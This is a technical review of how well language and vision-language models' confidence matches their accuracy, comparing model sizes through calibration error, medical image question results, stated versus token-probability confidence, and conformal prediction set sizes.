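If confidence stays the same, ECE can fall only because accuracy rose.

A hypothetical small model that is right 55% of the time with a mean confidence of 85% has an ECE of 0.30. A larger model with the same confidence and 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.15, but so does a model that is still right 55% of the time and has lowered its mean confidence to 70%. A lower ECE therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more accurate or more cautious. A model with 70% accuracy and 100% mean confidence has the same ECE as the small model, 0.30, despite being more accurate.

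ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. This bound is useful when a paper reports accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, a model that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above its error rate.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports text-only results for Qwen2.5 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 22.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 78.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and ECE fell from 0.631 to 0.129. The upper limit on mean confidence rose only from 0.855 to 0.914. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of vision-language models on degraded images, describes it as a recurring finding in language models that most of the gain in calibration comes from accuracy and that overconfidence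 persists at every size tested.

### Medical images, from 2 to 38 billion parameters

Byun and colleagues tested whether the same happens with images. They compared eight general-purpose models from three families on 2,012 questions about 799 medical images from three public test sets (VQA-RAD, the English part of SLAKE, and VQA-Med-2019). A third of the questions had yes/no answers and the rest were open-ended. They measured confidence as agreement among 20 sampled answers.

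A small language model, Qwen3-4B, grouped open-ended answers that meant the same thing and marked them right or wrong. It was stricter than a human expert: in a check of 125 answers, weighted towards disputed cases, it accepted 64 and the expert accepted 77. Strict marking lowers measured accuracy and so exaggerates overconfidence, though probably by much less than the gaps in the table.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE | AUROC |
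|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.316 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.340 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.601 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.227 | 0.752 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.204 | 0.730 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.231 | 0.714 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.670 |
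| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.632 |

From the smallest Qwen3-VL to the largest, accuracy rose by 0.089 and confidence by 0.094, so the gap between them barely changed. It was 0.298 for the smallest model and 0.304 for the largest, a difference within sampling error, since each gap has a standard error of roughly 0.01 with about 2,000 questions. In the text-only case, by contrast, confidence started near its ceiling and accuracy rose towards it. Here the smallest model's confidence was further below the ceiling, and the larger models' confidence was much closer to it. The 2-billion-parameter model's mean confidence of 0.860 implies an error rate of 14%, but its actual error rate was 44%, about three times as high. The 32-billion model's confidence implies an error rate of 4.6%, but its actual rate was 35%, between seven and eight times as high. By this ratio, the largest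 Qwen3-VL was the most overconfident of the three, despite having about the same gap as the smallest.

In LLaVA-NeXT, confidence rose by 0.111 and accuracy by only 0.038. The larger model was more accurate and clearly worse calibrated.

InternVL3's results are harder to interpret because its 38-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 8-billion one. Nearly all of the drop came from VQA-Med-2019, where accuracy fell from 46.4% to 23.0% while confidence stayed at about 0.65. On the other two test sets, the two models were within about two percentage points of each other. Because accuracy halved on only one of the three sets, the larger model may have a problem with the format or style of its answers there, although Byun and colleagues do not trace the cause. Averaging the other two sets by number of questions gives overconfidence gaps of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15 for the three InternVL3 sizes.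 The decrease from 0.19 to 0.15 came from lower confidence, not higher accuracy. It is the best evidence in this study of a larger model becoming more cautious, but it depends on leaving out a quarter of the questions.

Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next size up in its family, separately for yes/no questions, open-ended questions and all questions together. They measured calibration with ACE, the version of calibration error with equally filled bins. The larger model had lower error in 8 of the 15 comparisons and higher error in 7, and error rose by 0.012 on average. Five of the comparisons reuse the same answers, because "all questions" combines the other two groups. Without them, the larger model had lower error in 6 of 10 comparisons (four of five for yes/no questions and two of five for open-ended ones), but the average error still rose by 0.012.

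These counts rule out a large and general benefit from size. Size may still have an effect, because the families behaved differently and averaging over them hides those differences. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, changed more consistently, falling at every step up in size in all three families. Some of that fall may come from the larger models' remaining errors being harder to detect, but in InternVL3 AUROC also fell at the step where accuracy dropped.

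The confidence signal, which is agreement among 20 samples, is part of the problem. On SLAKE's yes/no questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a mean confidence of 1.000, meaning that essentially all 20 samples agreed on every question. Its accuracy was 80.3%, so its ECE was the same as its error rate, 0.197, and its AUROC was 0.5. When samples agree this closely, ECE adds no information beyond accuracy.

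With a different signal, the trend can even reverse. On the open-ended questions, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's ECE from 0.356 to 0.401 when confidence came from sampling. When Byun and colleagues asked the same two models to state their confidence as a percentage, ECE fell from 0.414 to 0.363, and AUROC rose from 0.590 to 0.710. The prompts differed, so the answers may have differed too. Still, the same pair of models supports opposite conclusions about size, depending on how one asks. (Correcting the scores afterwards with labelled examples reduced the error far more than any change of size or prompt did.)

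### Stated confidence at 7 and 72 billion parameters

Xuan and colleagues studied only stated confidence, across a wider range of subjects. They asked about 14 closed and open models to reason step by step, answer, and give a confidence from 0 to 100%, and they computed ECE with ten bins. Their clearest size comparison is between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The tests in the table are MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images and, here, ten answer options; MathVision and MathVista, both sets of visual math problems; and Visual SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions about pictures. The column for highest possible mean confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

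| Test | Accuracy, 7B → 72B | ECE, 7B → 72B | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.387 → 0.538 | 0.496 → 0.392 | 0.883 → 0.930 | 0.593 → 0.658 |
| MathVision | 0.249 → 0.408 | 0.660 → 0.580 | 0.909 → 0.988 | 0.547 → 0.510 |
| MathVista | 0.455 → 0.499 | 0.418 → 0.466 | 0.873 → 0.965 | 0.611 → 0.581 |
| Visual SimpleQA | 0.322 → 0.496 | 0.252 → 0.371 | not comparable | 0.785 → 0.564 |

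On MMMU-Pro and MathVision, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose. If both models were overconfident throughout, the larger one stated higher confidence on both tests, and its ECE was lower only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. That assumption is reasonable for MathVision, where Xuan and colleagues' calibration curves show overconfidence over a wide range. ECE also fell on all three parts of VideoMMMU, a test on educational videos, where the larger model was 13 to 17 percentage points more accurate. On MathVista, accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points, too little to offset the apparent rise in confidence, so ECE rose.

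MMMU-Pro allows a direct check on this account because its questions also come in a four-option version. Going from four options to ten lowers accuracy without changing the model. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy fell by 0.106 and ECE rose by 0.112, while for the 7-billion version the changes were 0.141 and 0.152. The upper limit on confidence moved by about 0.01 in each. Neither model's confidence seems to have dropped noticeably when the questions got harder, so ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell.

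On Visual SimpleQA, Xuan and colleagues computed ECE only over the questions a model attempted, so a model that declines the hardest questions is not scored on them. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model attempted only half the questions. If its 32.2% accuracy counts the rest as wrong, it was right on 64% of its attempts, and a stated confidence of 90% would give an ECE of about 0.26, close to the reported 0.252. The larger model could then have a higher ECE merely because it attempted more questions. This explanation is a guess, but two other results suggest that the rise is not a general effect of size. ECE fell from 0.381 to 0.257 for the same pair when the questions were text only, and from 0.603 to 0.272 for the previous generation, Qwen2-VL, on the version with images.

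The MathVista scores look odd too. All 14 models with MathVista results, including OpenAI's o3, scored between 40% and 50%, although they ranged from 18% to 56% on the harder MathVision. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) reports 67.9% on MathVista for a model with only 4 billion parameters. A shared ceiling near 50% may mean that the scoring rejected many correct answers. If so, this would have inflated every model's ECE, and the increase from 0.418 to 0.466 is weak evidence that size made calibration worse.

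Qwen2-VL's calibration improved more with size than its successor's did. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, its ECE fell from 0.594 to 0.411 on MMMU-Pro and from 0.793 to 0.661 on MathVision, though 0.661 is still poor. Both reductions were slightly larger than the gains in accuracy, so the larger model may also have been a little less confident.

OpenAI's o3 was much better calibrated than all of these models, with an ECE of 0.047 on MMMU-Pro and an accuracy of 73.7%. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 was nearly as accurate, at 70.4%, but had an ECE of 0.245. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so o3's mean confidence must have been between 0.69 and 0.78, well below the Qwen models' apparent confidence of around 0.9. Xuan and colleagues credit training that lets o3 and the smaller o4-mini use images within their reasoning. Consistent with this, o4-mini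 was better calibrated than o1 on MMMU-Pro, with an ECE of 0.174, although it was less accurate. However, OpenAI discloses neither the models' sizes nor their training, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. The o3 result does show that a vision-language model can have low calibration error without near-perfect accuracy.

Changing the prompt reduced calibration error about as much as a tenfold increase in model size. Xuan and colleagues tried a two-step prompt in which the model describes the image and rates its confidence in the description before solving the problem. On IsoBench, which has problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and chess, this prompt reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on images from 0.467 to 0.424. The 72-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.431 with the ordinary prompt. The two-step prompt helped the larger model more, reducing its ECE to 0.365,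 and about half of that improvement came from higher accuracy.

### The same problem as image and as text

IsoBench presents each problem both as an image and as text. A function might appear as a plot or a formula, and a network as a drawing or a table of its connections. Both versions have the same content, so any difference in a model's results comes from how it handles the form of the input.

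| Model | Accuracy, image / text | ECE, image / text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.477 / 0.673 | 0.467 / 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.537 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.752 / 0.859 | 0.216 / 0.131 |
| o3 | 0.795 / 0.897 | 0.037 / 0.081 |

For both Qwen models, ECE differs between the text and image versions by almost as much as accuracy does. The models apparently stated about the same confidence whether they read a formula or looked at its plot, even though they were much less accurate with plots. This is clearest in the mathematics problems, where the 72-billion-parameter model solved 99.1% as text, with an ECE of 0.008, and 60.3% as images, with an ECE of 0.353.

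The larger model's advantage was also mostly in text. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced ECE by 0.084 on the text versions and by 0.036 on the images, so the gap between image and text ECE widened from 0.183 to 0.231. This pattern would be expected if the added parameters improve reasoning more than visual perception. It also means that text-only results likely overstate how much size improves calibration on questions about images.

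Similarly, ECE rose when Xuan and colleagues put the whole MMMU-Pro question inside the picture, so that the model had to read it there. It went from 0.496 to 0.516 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.392 to 0.431 for the larger one. Even o3's ECE rose, from 0.047 to 0.077.

### Newer families

Xiao and colleagues provide the most detailed 2026 comparison of stated confidence at two model sizes. As baselines for a new training method, they tested the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models without that training on 13 benchmarks, most of them mathematical. Average accuracy was 51.6% for the smaller model and 61.0% for the larger, while average ECE was 0.421 and 0.401. The larger model had lower ECE on seven benchmarks and higher ECE on six. If both models had been equally confident, and overconfident throughout, ECE should have fallen by as much as accuracy rose, about 0.09, instead of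 0.02.

Some of this calibration error must come from underconfidence. On CLEVR, which asks about simple rendered shapes, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.332. Full confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.09, so at least 0.242 of the error must be underconfidence, and the model's mean confidence must be at least 15 points below its accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost the same accuracy and an ECE of 0.025. ECE exceeded the error rate, which implies some underconfidence, on six of the 13 benchmarks for the larger model and on two for the smaller one. Either the larger model often stated very low confidence in correct answers, or the scoring had a similar effect, for instance by counting a missing confidence value as zero.

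*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the measurement. Over ten of the same benchmarks, it reports an average ECE of 0.402 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.432 for the other Qwen3-VL model. In a separate comparison with InternVL3.5-8B, also averaged over ten benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has an ECE of 0.275, close to InternVL's 0.300. The two figures for the same model differ by 0.127, about four times the difference between the two sizes. With this much variation, a change of 0.02 or 0.03 between neighboring sizes is not evidence that size affects calibration.

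Results for larger and newer systems are less direct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, found that the larger model in each generation of a closed family had a lower Brier score. Claude Opus models beat Claude Sonnet models at each release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 against 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than the 0.25 expected from a constant confidence of 50%. This is the most favorable recent evidence that size helps, but "larger" here refers to product tiers with undisclosed parameter counts. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so some of the advantage would remain even if the larger models were no better at estimating whether their answers were correct.

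Newer models are more accurate than those that Xuan and colleagues tested. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report 73% accuracy on MMMU-Pro for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B, and 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model with 85% accuracy that always gave 93% confidence would have an ECE of only 0.08, a fifth of the ECE of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. According to Yang and colleagues, a model can also reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking whether it read the particular image correctly.

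### What medical and multiple-choice tests can show

The format of a question limits how large calibration error can get. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on balanced yes/no questions, 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so a model that guesses with complete confidence would have ECEs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In the medical study by Byun and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was more confident on yes/no questions than on open-ended ones (0.980 against 0.925), but its ECE was only about half as large (0.219 against 0.401) because it got more of them right. Comparing a small model on one format with a large model on another would therefore not isolate the effect of size. Multiple-choice questions are a good format for comparing sizes because they need no judge to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing.

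Multiple-choice tests are less useful for measuring whether a model abstains when it should. Seifi and colleagues found that models declined to answer much less often on multiple-choice questions than on questions calling for a short phrase or a sentence, and they suggest that a list of options pushes the model to choose one. Radiologists' questions rarely come with such a list. A test that always includes the right answer among the options would also reveal little about whether larger models are better at recognizing when none of the answers they can produce fits the image.

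Another weakness of yes/no tests is that the overall ECE depends on the mix of right answers in the test. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) illustrates this with 13,077 judgments by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL about the common ground between two speakers in a dialogue about maps. Showing the model both maps, instead of the text alone, lowered its overall ECE from 0.249 to 0.174 but raised it from 0.235 to 0.403 on the cases where the right answer was "no". Results split this way need care, because even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on the rarer answer. For example, if 80% of the right answers are "yes" and the model always says "yes" with 80% confidence, it is calibrated overall but wrong on every "no". A larger model that leans more towards "yes" could therefore improve its ECE on one test set and worsen it on another.

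Medical tests are informative because they apply general-purpose models to specialized images in a field where mistakes are serious. Byun and colleagues found overconfidence on these tests in every model family and at every size. But the range of images is narrow, since VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain only X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and some groups of questions are small. VQA-Med-2019 has only 64 yes/no questions, so accuracy on them is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Accuracy also rose little with size, by 9 points for Qwen3-VL from 2 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL on MMMU-Pro from 7 to 72 billion. With so little gain in accuracy, ECE could not have fallen much unless the larger models had also become less confident. On everyday photographs or documents, where a larger model might gain more accuracy, the same confidence levels would produce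 a larger fall in ECE as size increases.

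## The size of prediction sets

The best published case that larger vision-language models are better at uncertainty relies on the number of answer options a model cannot rule out, rather than on calibration error. Narrowing a four-option question to "A or C" gives the user information that keeping all four options would not. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) measured the average size of these prediction sets for 18 models. Larger models in a family usually had smaller sets, and the paper concludes that models that know more also know better what they don't know. The finding mostly holds up, but it is weak support for the conclusion, because sets can shrink while confidence stays badly calibrated.

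### How conformal prediction builds a set

*Conformal prediction* is a procedure that uses a model's option probabilities to build sets of options with a chosen chance of containing the right answer. It needs a sample of labelled questions, the calibration sample, drawn in the same way as the questions the model will answer later. The user picks an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, usually 0.1, then follows three steps.

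1. For each of the $n$ calibration questions, compute a score for the correct option that is high when the model found that option implausible. The simplest score, known as LAC (for "least ambiguous classifier"), is one minus the option's probability: $s(x,y)=1-p_y(x)$.
2. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold $\hat q$.
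3. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep all those with $s(x,y)\le\hat q$.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, and the model gave their correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. For $\alpha=0.1$ the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The procedure therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Three new questions might come out like this:

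| New question | A | B | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | A |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | A, B |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | A, B, C, D |

The average set size is 7/3, or about 2.3 options.

The procedure works because a new question is no different in kind from the nine calibration questions. The score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds all nine others only one time in ten. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, give the general result: the share of sets that contain the right answer, called *coverage*, is at least $1-\alpha$ on average, and there is also an upper bound of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. (The upper bound assumes that no scores are tied.)

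Even a model whose probabilities are pure noise reaches 90% coverage, by keeping 90% of the options on average. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* that small sets depend on how well the score ranks true answers ahead of false ones.

Coverage is also an average over all questions, so it can be lower for some of them. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, a study of text-only models, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) grouped one model's answers by set size. When LAC left only one option, that option was right 80% of the time, so a user who took it as 90% certain would have seen twice as many errors as expected. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), also on text-only models, reports 90% coverage overall but only 78% on Arabic surgery questions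 for one model.

A second score, *adaptive prediction sets* (APS), is meant to even out such differences. An option's APS score is its probability plus the probabilities of all options ranked above it. In the second question of the example, B scores 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80. APS usually produces larger sets than LAC.

### The evidence for larger models

Azad and colleagues used six multiple-choice datasets with five to ten options per question, covering school science, university subjects, mathematics and medicine. They told the models to reply with only a letter, read the probabilities of the letters, and used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. They averaged set sizes over LAC, APS and a "margin" score. Their printed formula for the margin score uses only the two highest probabilities for each question, so every option would get the same score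 and every set would be full or empty. But the margin sets they report for InternVL3-8B on ScienceQA, the school science questions, average 1.0 option and contain the right answer 92% of the time. Full or empty sets could not produce both figures, so they must have computed something else, which makes LAC and APS easier to interpret.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean set size, three scores | LAC only | APS only |
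|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 40.0% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 51.1% | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.8% | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.9% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.0% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.5% | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.4% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
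| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.8% | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Average set size fell with model size in all four families, and under LAC it fell with every increase in size. The drop was largest in InternVL3. On MMMU-Pro, which has ten options, the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3 needed 9.0 of them on average, about as many as a model with no information would need, and the 8-billion version needed 7.4. The larger model's coverage over all six datasets was slightly higher (92.3% against 91.5%), so its sets were not smaller because they missed more right answers. This is evidence that the larger models had more useful probabilities.

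Model size did not predict set size well between model families. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 had the same average set size as the 27-billion Gemma 3 and the 72-billion Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy was a better predictor, and Azad and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and set size.

The letter-only format may also have lowered the larger models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 25.6% on MMMU-Pro here, compared with the 53.8% that Xuan and colleagues measured when they let it reason step by step. The set sizes therefore describe the models' immediate answers, and model size could have a different effect after reasoning.

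The closed models add little to the comparison. Azad and colleagues list GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini at 1.5 billion parameters each without a source, and OpenAI has not published either model's size. They also list the open model Llama 4 Scout at 7 billion, although Meta gives 109 billion in total and 17 billion active per token. Any trend across all the models based on these sizes is therefore unreliable.

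Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked them to write down a likelihood for each option. They checked this substitute on GPT-4o mini, where the written likelihoods had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the actual token probabilities. The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, including accuracy, are also identical on all six datasets. Two models could hardly match exactly on tests that range from school science to MMMU-Pro, so a copying error seems likely.

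### What a smaller set measures

LAC sets don't depend on whether the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose we square every probability in the worked example. The lowest probability given to a correct answer on the calibration questions falls from 0.15 to 0.0225, and the cutoff falls with it. In the second question, B drops from 0.25 to 0.0625 and stays in the set, while C drops from 0.12 to 0.0144 and stays out. All three sets stay the same, as they would under any adjustment that keeps all the probabilities in the same order, both within and across questions. Like AUROC, average LAC set size measures ranking, so a model could be overconfident by 5 percentage points or by 50 and have the same sets.

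Temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, can slightly change the order across questions, but it has little effect on LAC. Dabah and Tirer tested it on image classifiers. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the average LAC set shrank from 1.62 to 1.57 classes, while the average APS set grew from 5.31 to 9.14.

In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same for APS with six calibration methods. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.088 to 0.036 but enlarged the average APS set from 4.91 to 6.69 classes. They also proved that lowering the temperature, which makes a model more confident, tightens an upper bound on the expected size of APS sets. These classifiers chose among 100 classes or more, and calibration probably enlarges sets less when there are five or six options. In the text-only medical study, raw and recalibrated probabilities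 gave sets of similar average size.

The results of Azad and colleagues contain a more direct test, because they also report each model's average entropy, a measure of how widely its probability spreads over the options. Entropy is a weighted average of the values $-\log p_k$, none of which is smaller than $-\log p_{\max}$, so it puts a lower limit on confidence:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\;\ge\;-\log p_{\max}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}\ge e^{-H}$$

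On MMMU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B had an average entropy of 0.121, so its mean confidence was at least 0.88. Its accuracy was only 26.7%, so its overconfidence gap and its ECE were both more than 0.6. Conformal prediction compensated by keeping an average of 8.2 of the ten options in the prediction set. Low entropy means high confidence, whether or not the answers are right, but Azad and colleagues interpret it as better calibration and rank Gemma first on it.

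Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024) had already measured both set size and ECE in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. They tested more than 20 models on five datasets, giving every question six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", and averaged the set sizes from LAC and APS. Among the ten models in their main comparison, Qwen-VL-Chat had the largest sets (3.07 options) and the lowest ECE (0.035). LLaVA-v1.6-13B had the smallest sets (2.36) but only the fifth-lowest ECE. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between set size and ECE is close to zero (−0.18). Kostumov and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust ECE, since it lacks conformal prediction's formal guarantee. A simpler explanation is that set size and ECE measure different things, and that the guarantee concerns coverage, not the model's own confidence.

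Average set size over all questions can't show whether larger models' uncertainty tracks their errors more closely. That requires checking whether their sets are larger on the questions they get wrong. Ye and colleagues did this for one text-only model, InternLM-7B, and found that its accuracy fell from 87% on questions with one option in the set to 13% on those with six. A proper test of the claim would compare this pattern in small and large vision-language models, ideally on questions of similar difficulty for each.

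### Cases where the larger model had larger sets

Azad and colleagues write in the abstract published in March 2026 that larger models "consistently" do better, but their results include exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's prediction sets were slightly larger on average than those of the 3-billion-parameter version on MMMU's university questions (3.5 against 3.3) and AI2D's science diagrams (2.7 against 2.6), although the larger model was more accurate on both.

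These two exceptions come from APS, where the larger model's sets were clearly larger, at 3.8 against 3.3 on MMMU and 4.2 against 3.4 on AI2D. Under LAC its sets were slightly smaller, at 3.0 against 3.1 on MMMU and 1.8 against 2.0 on AI2D.

The APS sets also contained the right answer far more often than intended. On AI2D, coverage was 97.8% for the smaller model and 98.7% for the larger, but it should have been very close to 90% with over a thousand calibration questions. Xi and colleagues saw excess coverage and large APS sets when they made a classifier extremely confident, because the computer rounded tiny probabilities to zero. Code that keeps one option too many would have a similar effect. Whatever the cause, 90% coverage doesn't require much of the extra size under APS, so the Qwen exceptions are poor evidence that the larger model was less able to rule out wrong answers.

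The same problem affects other studies that average the two scores. Kostumov and colleagues note that Monkey-Chat, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, was 12 percentage points more accurate on AI2D than the smaller MoE-LLaVA-Phi2 but had larger sets (3.19 against 2.92). Under LAC alone, Monkey-Chat's sets were smaller (2.35 against 2.49). Ye and colleagues, who also averaged over LAC and APS, studied text-only models and found that Qwen-72B had larger sets than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension and on choosing replies in a dialogue, despite being more accurate.

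*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example of how much the scores can differ. For the text-only Qwen-14B on a sentence-completion test, LAC kept exactly one option per question and reached 92% coverage, while APS kept three and reached 99.8%.

LLaVA-1.5 is another exception on MMMU, where the 13-billion-parameter model had larger sets than the 7-billion one under all three scores (3.9 against 3.7 on average). The larger model was also less accurate (33.2% against 35.0%), and its coverage was about three points higher, which by itself requires larger sets.

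### How much larger a model has to be

Kostumov and colleagues were more cautious about size than Azad and colleagues, suggesting that uncertainty falls only when the language model becomes very much larger. In LLaVA-v1.6, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy by two percentage points but reduced the average prediction set only from 2.41 to 2.36 options. In MobileVLM V2, going from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters also raised accuracy but hardly changed set size. Sets became much smaller in LLaVA-v1.6 at 34 billion parameters, and they also shrank in Yi-VL between 6 and 34 billion.

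InternVL3 does not fit that rule, since its average set shrank by half an option between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose by 11 percentage points at that step, compared with 2 points for LLaVA-v1.6 between 7 and 13 billion. The gain in accuracy seems to matter more than the number of parameters added, though higher accuracy did not bring smaller sets in MobileVLM V2.

On the same five datasets, Tayebati and colleagues found that the average LAC set for LLaVA-v1.6 shrank from 1.78 options at 7 billion parameters to 1.69 at 13 billion and 1.38 at 34 billion. AUROC for detecting wrong answers, computed with LAC, rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and then 0.74, whereas AUROC fell with size in the medical comparison by Byun and colleagues. But the 34-billion-parameter model is built on a Yi language model and the two smaller ones on Vicuna, so the largest improvement coincides with a change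 of language model.

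## Token probability and stated confidence

Prediction sets depend on token probabilities, and most of the evidence from these sets suggests that larger models rank their answers better. Users of many closed models can see only stated confidence. Two studies by one researcher, both from July 2026, compared the two signals directly on small open models. Token probability was much better at separating right from wrong answers. It also seemed to improve far more with model size, though this finding is less well supported than the first.

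### Why the signals can differ

A model produces token probabilities even when it isn't asked for its confidence. When it answers "ramen", the probabilities of other dishes show how close the choice was. Stated confidence is a number the model writes as text, which it chooses using a new set of probabilities over digits. Its earlier uncertainty can influence these probabilities, but it may also have learned that "90" usually goes there. A model that always picks the most likely token will then write 90 every time, even if 60 was a close second on some questions. Stating confidence also requires following a format instruction, which is a different skill from judging an answer.

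The signals can differ widely in AUROC, as Dang and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL show. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.993 | 0.692 |
| MMBench | 0.904 | 0.459 |
| AI2D | 0.879 | 0.570 |
| ConBench | 0.857 | 0.359 |
| MMStar | 0.683 | 0.439 |
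| MMMU-Pro | 0.567 | 0.720 |

On three benchmarks, stated confidence was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the model tended to give higher numbers to its wrong answers. Format failures may be part of the reason, since Dang and colleagues counted every missing number as 50%. Their precision-recall scores imply an accuracy of about 88% on MMBench, so if every number had been missing, the ECE would have been 0.38, close to the actual 0.376. But ConBench had a similar ECE at an accuracy of about 78%, where missing numbers alone would give only 0.28.

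Token probability is usually the better signal on these tests, but it can fail badly on hard questions. On MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better for more than one model. For the 4-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 on that test, compared with 0.32 for token probability.

### Food photographs at 2 billion parameters

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish, one of them correct. Ferdous showed the models each photograph clean and at three levels each of JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution, for a total of 19 conditions.

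The prompt for Qwen2-VL gave a sample reply, "pizza" with a confidence of 85, and asked for the same two-line format. Token probability was the plain average of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The average excluded the digits of the stated confidence, since including them would have mixed the two signals.

The average stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On clean photographs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for token probability. Ferdous suggests that small models give a stock response when asked for their confidence, but concedes that the prompt may have encouraged this. SmolVLM gave only one usable confidence value in fifteen attempts, which tested three prompts on each of five photographs. Its token probabilities ranked answers less well than Qwen2-VL's, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96.

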